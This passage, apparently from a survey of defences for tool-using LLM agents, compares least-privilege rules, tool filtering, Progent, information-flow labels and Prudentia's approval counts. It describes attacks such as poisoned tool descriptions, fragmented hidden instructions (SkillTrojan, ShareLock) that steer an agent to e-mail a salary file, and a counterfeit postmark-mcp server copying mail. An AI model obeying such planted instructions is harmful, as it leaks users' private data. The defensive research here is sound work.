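The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its job requires. For a local server, this means restricting the files and network addresses it can use, as MCPShield's guard does. For the agent, it means restricting which tools it can call and with what arguments.

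A script that formats database results, for instance, doesn't need internet access. If every script in a poisoned skill ran without a network connection, a payload like SkillTrojan's could still assemble itself and corrupt the results, but it couldn't send patient records directly to the attacker. This protection would work no matter how many fragments the payload had.

A host can also load only the tools that are relevant to the current task. When Shi and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, attack success fell from 42.3% to 10.3%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.4% to 69.1%, partly because a filter can remove a tool that a later step needs. Because the filter selects tools by relevance, attackers can write a description that makes a poisoned tool look relevant to almost any task.

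Enforcing rules outside the model gives little protection if the attacker can influence those rules. Progent, another defence in the same comparison, enforces detailed rules on each tool call, and a language model can generate those rules. Shi and colleagues wrote poisoned descriptions to mislead that model. Attacks still succeeded 19.6% of the time overall and 75% of the time on travel tasks, while task completion without an attack fell from 73.2% to 43.3%.

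Access rules also have a built-in limit, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. They only allow or deny an agent's use of a resource. Many tasks legitimately need both a private file and an e-mail tool, and once the agent has access to both, the rules don't control what data passes between them.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* argues on similar grounds that isolation has to apply to each capability and each data flow, not just to each installed server. Isolating a malicious server doesn't help if the harm happens in the trusted tools it steers. Isolation by server also doesn't restrict a single server that can both read private files and send messages.

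The paper recommends that no single run of an agent combine unrestricted access to secrets with unrestricted means of sending data out. A task that needs both can use two agents, one that reads the file and another that sends only the figures the user asked for. This adds a step to many ordinary office tasks, and someone has to define what the first agent may hand over.

### Rules for where data may go

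Fifty tools have 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible flows from one tool to another, too many to write a rule for each. In information-flow control, the host instead labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent combines data, and checks them before every tool call.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of label. One records whether data is trusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The other records who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

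The host allows a call with consequences, such as a payment, if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. It allows a call that sends data out if the agent decided on it in a trusted context or if every recipient may read the data. If a call doesn't meet these conditions, the host blocks it or asks a person.

The agent that warns a colleague about rain uses a forecast from outside, which makes its context untrusted. The e-mail can still go out because anyone may read a forecast. If the forecast contained a hidden instruction to send the salary file to a stranger, the host would stop the e-mail without needing to find the instruction, because the stranger isn't among the file's permitted readers.

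Now suppose the agent has read the salary file for some other reason. A language model can mix anything in its context into its answer, so the host has to assume the rain warning might contain salaries, and it blocks the warning too. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this label explosion, where every output eventually carries every label and the labels stop being useful.

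One remedy is to keep untrusted results out of the planner's context. The host stores each result under a name, and the planner passes the name to other tools without reading the content. If the content must be read, a second model with no tools reads it. In *SPA* (2026), the second model's output keeps the labels of its input, so an attacker can't make text trusted by having a model rewrite it. *SPA* also rejects a call if any argument is insufficiently trusted.

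Researchers designed most of these systems to handle malicious web pages and e-mails, which leaves a serious gap for poisoned tools. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the tools' own code is trustworthy. Tool descriptions also reach the planner before any tool result. If the host treats the descriptions as trusted, the context stays trusted even after ShareLock reconstructs an instruction from them, and the rules would allow the agent to send the salary file to anyone. If the host treats them as untrusted, the context is untrusted before the user types anything, and every payment needs a person's approval.

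The host can close part of this gap by checking the permitted readers on every outgoing call, even in a trusted context. Pinning a reviewed description isn't a good reason to label it trusted, because a share of a hidden instruction can pass the review.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that MCP require servers to label their tools and data, so that a host could automatically block private data from reaching a tool that writes to external systems. The paper acknowledges that labels from an open market would need a further source of trust. A malicious server can label its own tools as harmless, so for now an organisation would have to label outside tools itself. *APPA* (2026) is designed to work when only some tools have labels, so an organisation could at least start by labelling the most sensitive ones.

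### When a person has to decide

Earlier systems with data-flow rules completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than undefended agents. Kolluri and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because it counts every blocked call as a failure, whereas real products ask the user for approval. They therefore measure how often a person has to give that approval. Even basic data-flow rules cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss in completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning, and it cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with the previous best system.

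The number of approvals saved depends on the kind of task. Prudentia needed none on WASP, a benchmark where the agent can plan without reading untrusted content. It needs more when the result of one tool determines the next call. For example, if an e-mail contains a ten-item to-do list, the agent may need a separate approval for each item. Prudentia can instead ask the user to vouch for the whole e-mail once. This is much more convenient, but any instruction the user overlooks is then treated as trusted in all ten actions.

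*Compositional Threat Analysis* would require an independent decision, and where appropriate a person's approval, for access to credentials, messages to outsiders, running code, purchases, data exports and anything irreversible. The list seems sensible, but a busy agent could need several of these decisions in a single task. Li and colleagues object that IsolateGPT, which asks the user whenever one tool requests another's data, can cause permission fatigue. Requests from their malicious helpers always have a plausible reason, so a tired user is likely to agree.

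### Access that a tool legitimately holds

None of these measures controls what a tool does with data it is supposed to receive. An e-mail server has to receive the e-mails it sends, and the counterfeit postmark-mcp package secretly copied them to an extra recipient. Neither a host that checks recipients nor a person who approves each message would detect this, because their checks cover only the recipients the agent supplied.

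False answers are just as hard to block. An investment tool that starts recommending a particular stock on its fiftieth call breaks no access rule and sends no data anywhere. Data-flow rules can keep its advice from triggering a purchase without the user's approval, but a user who trusts the advice will approve the purchase.

An organisation can still limit what such a tool can misuse, for example by giving an e-mail server a mailbox used only for receipts or letting a file tool read only one folder. It can restore deleted files from separate backups that the agent can't alter, but it can't take back stolen data, so it makes sense to put most of the effort into the tools that read secrets.
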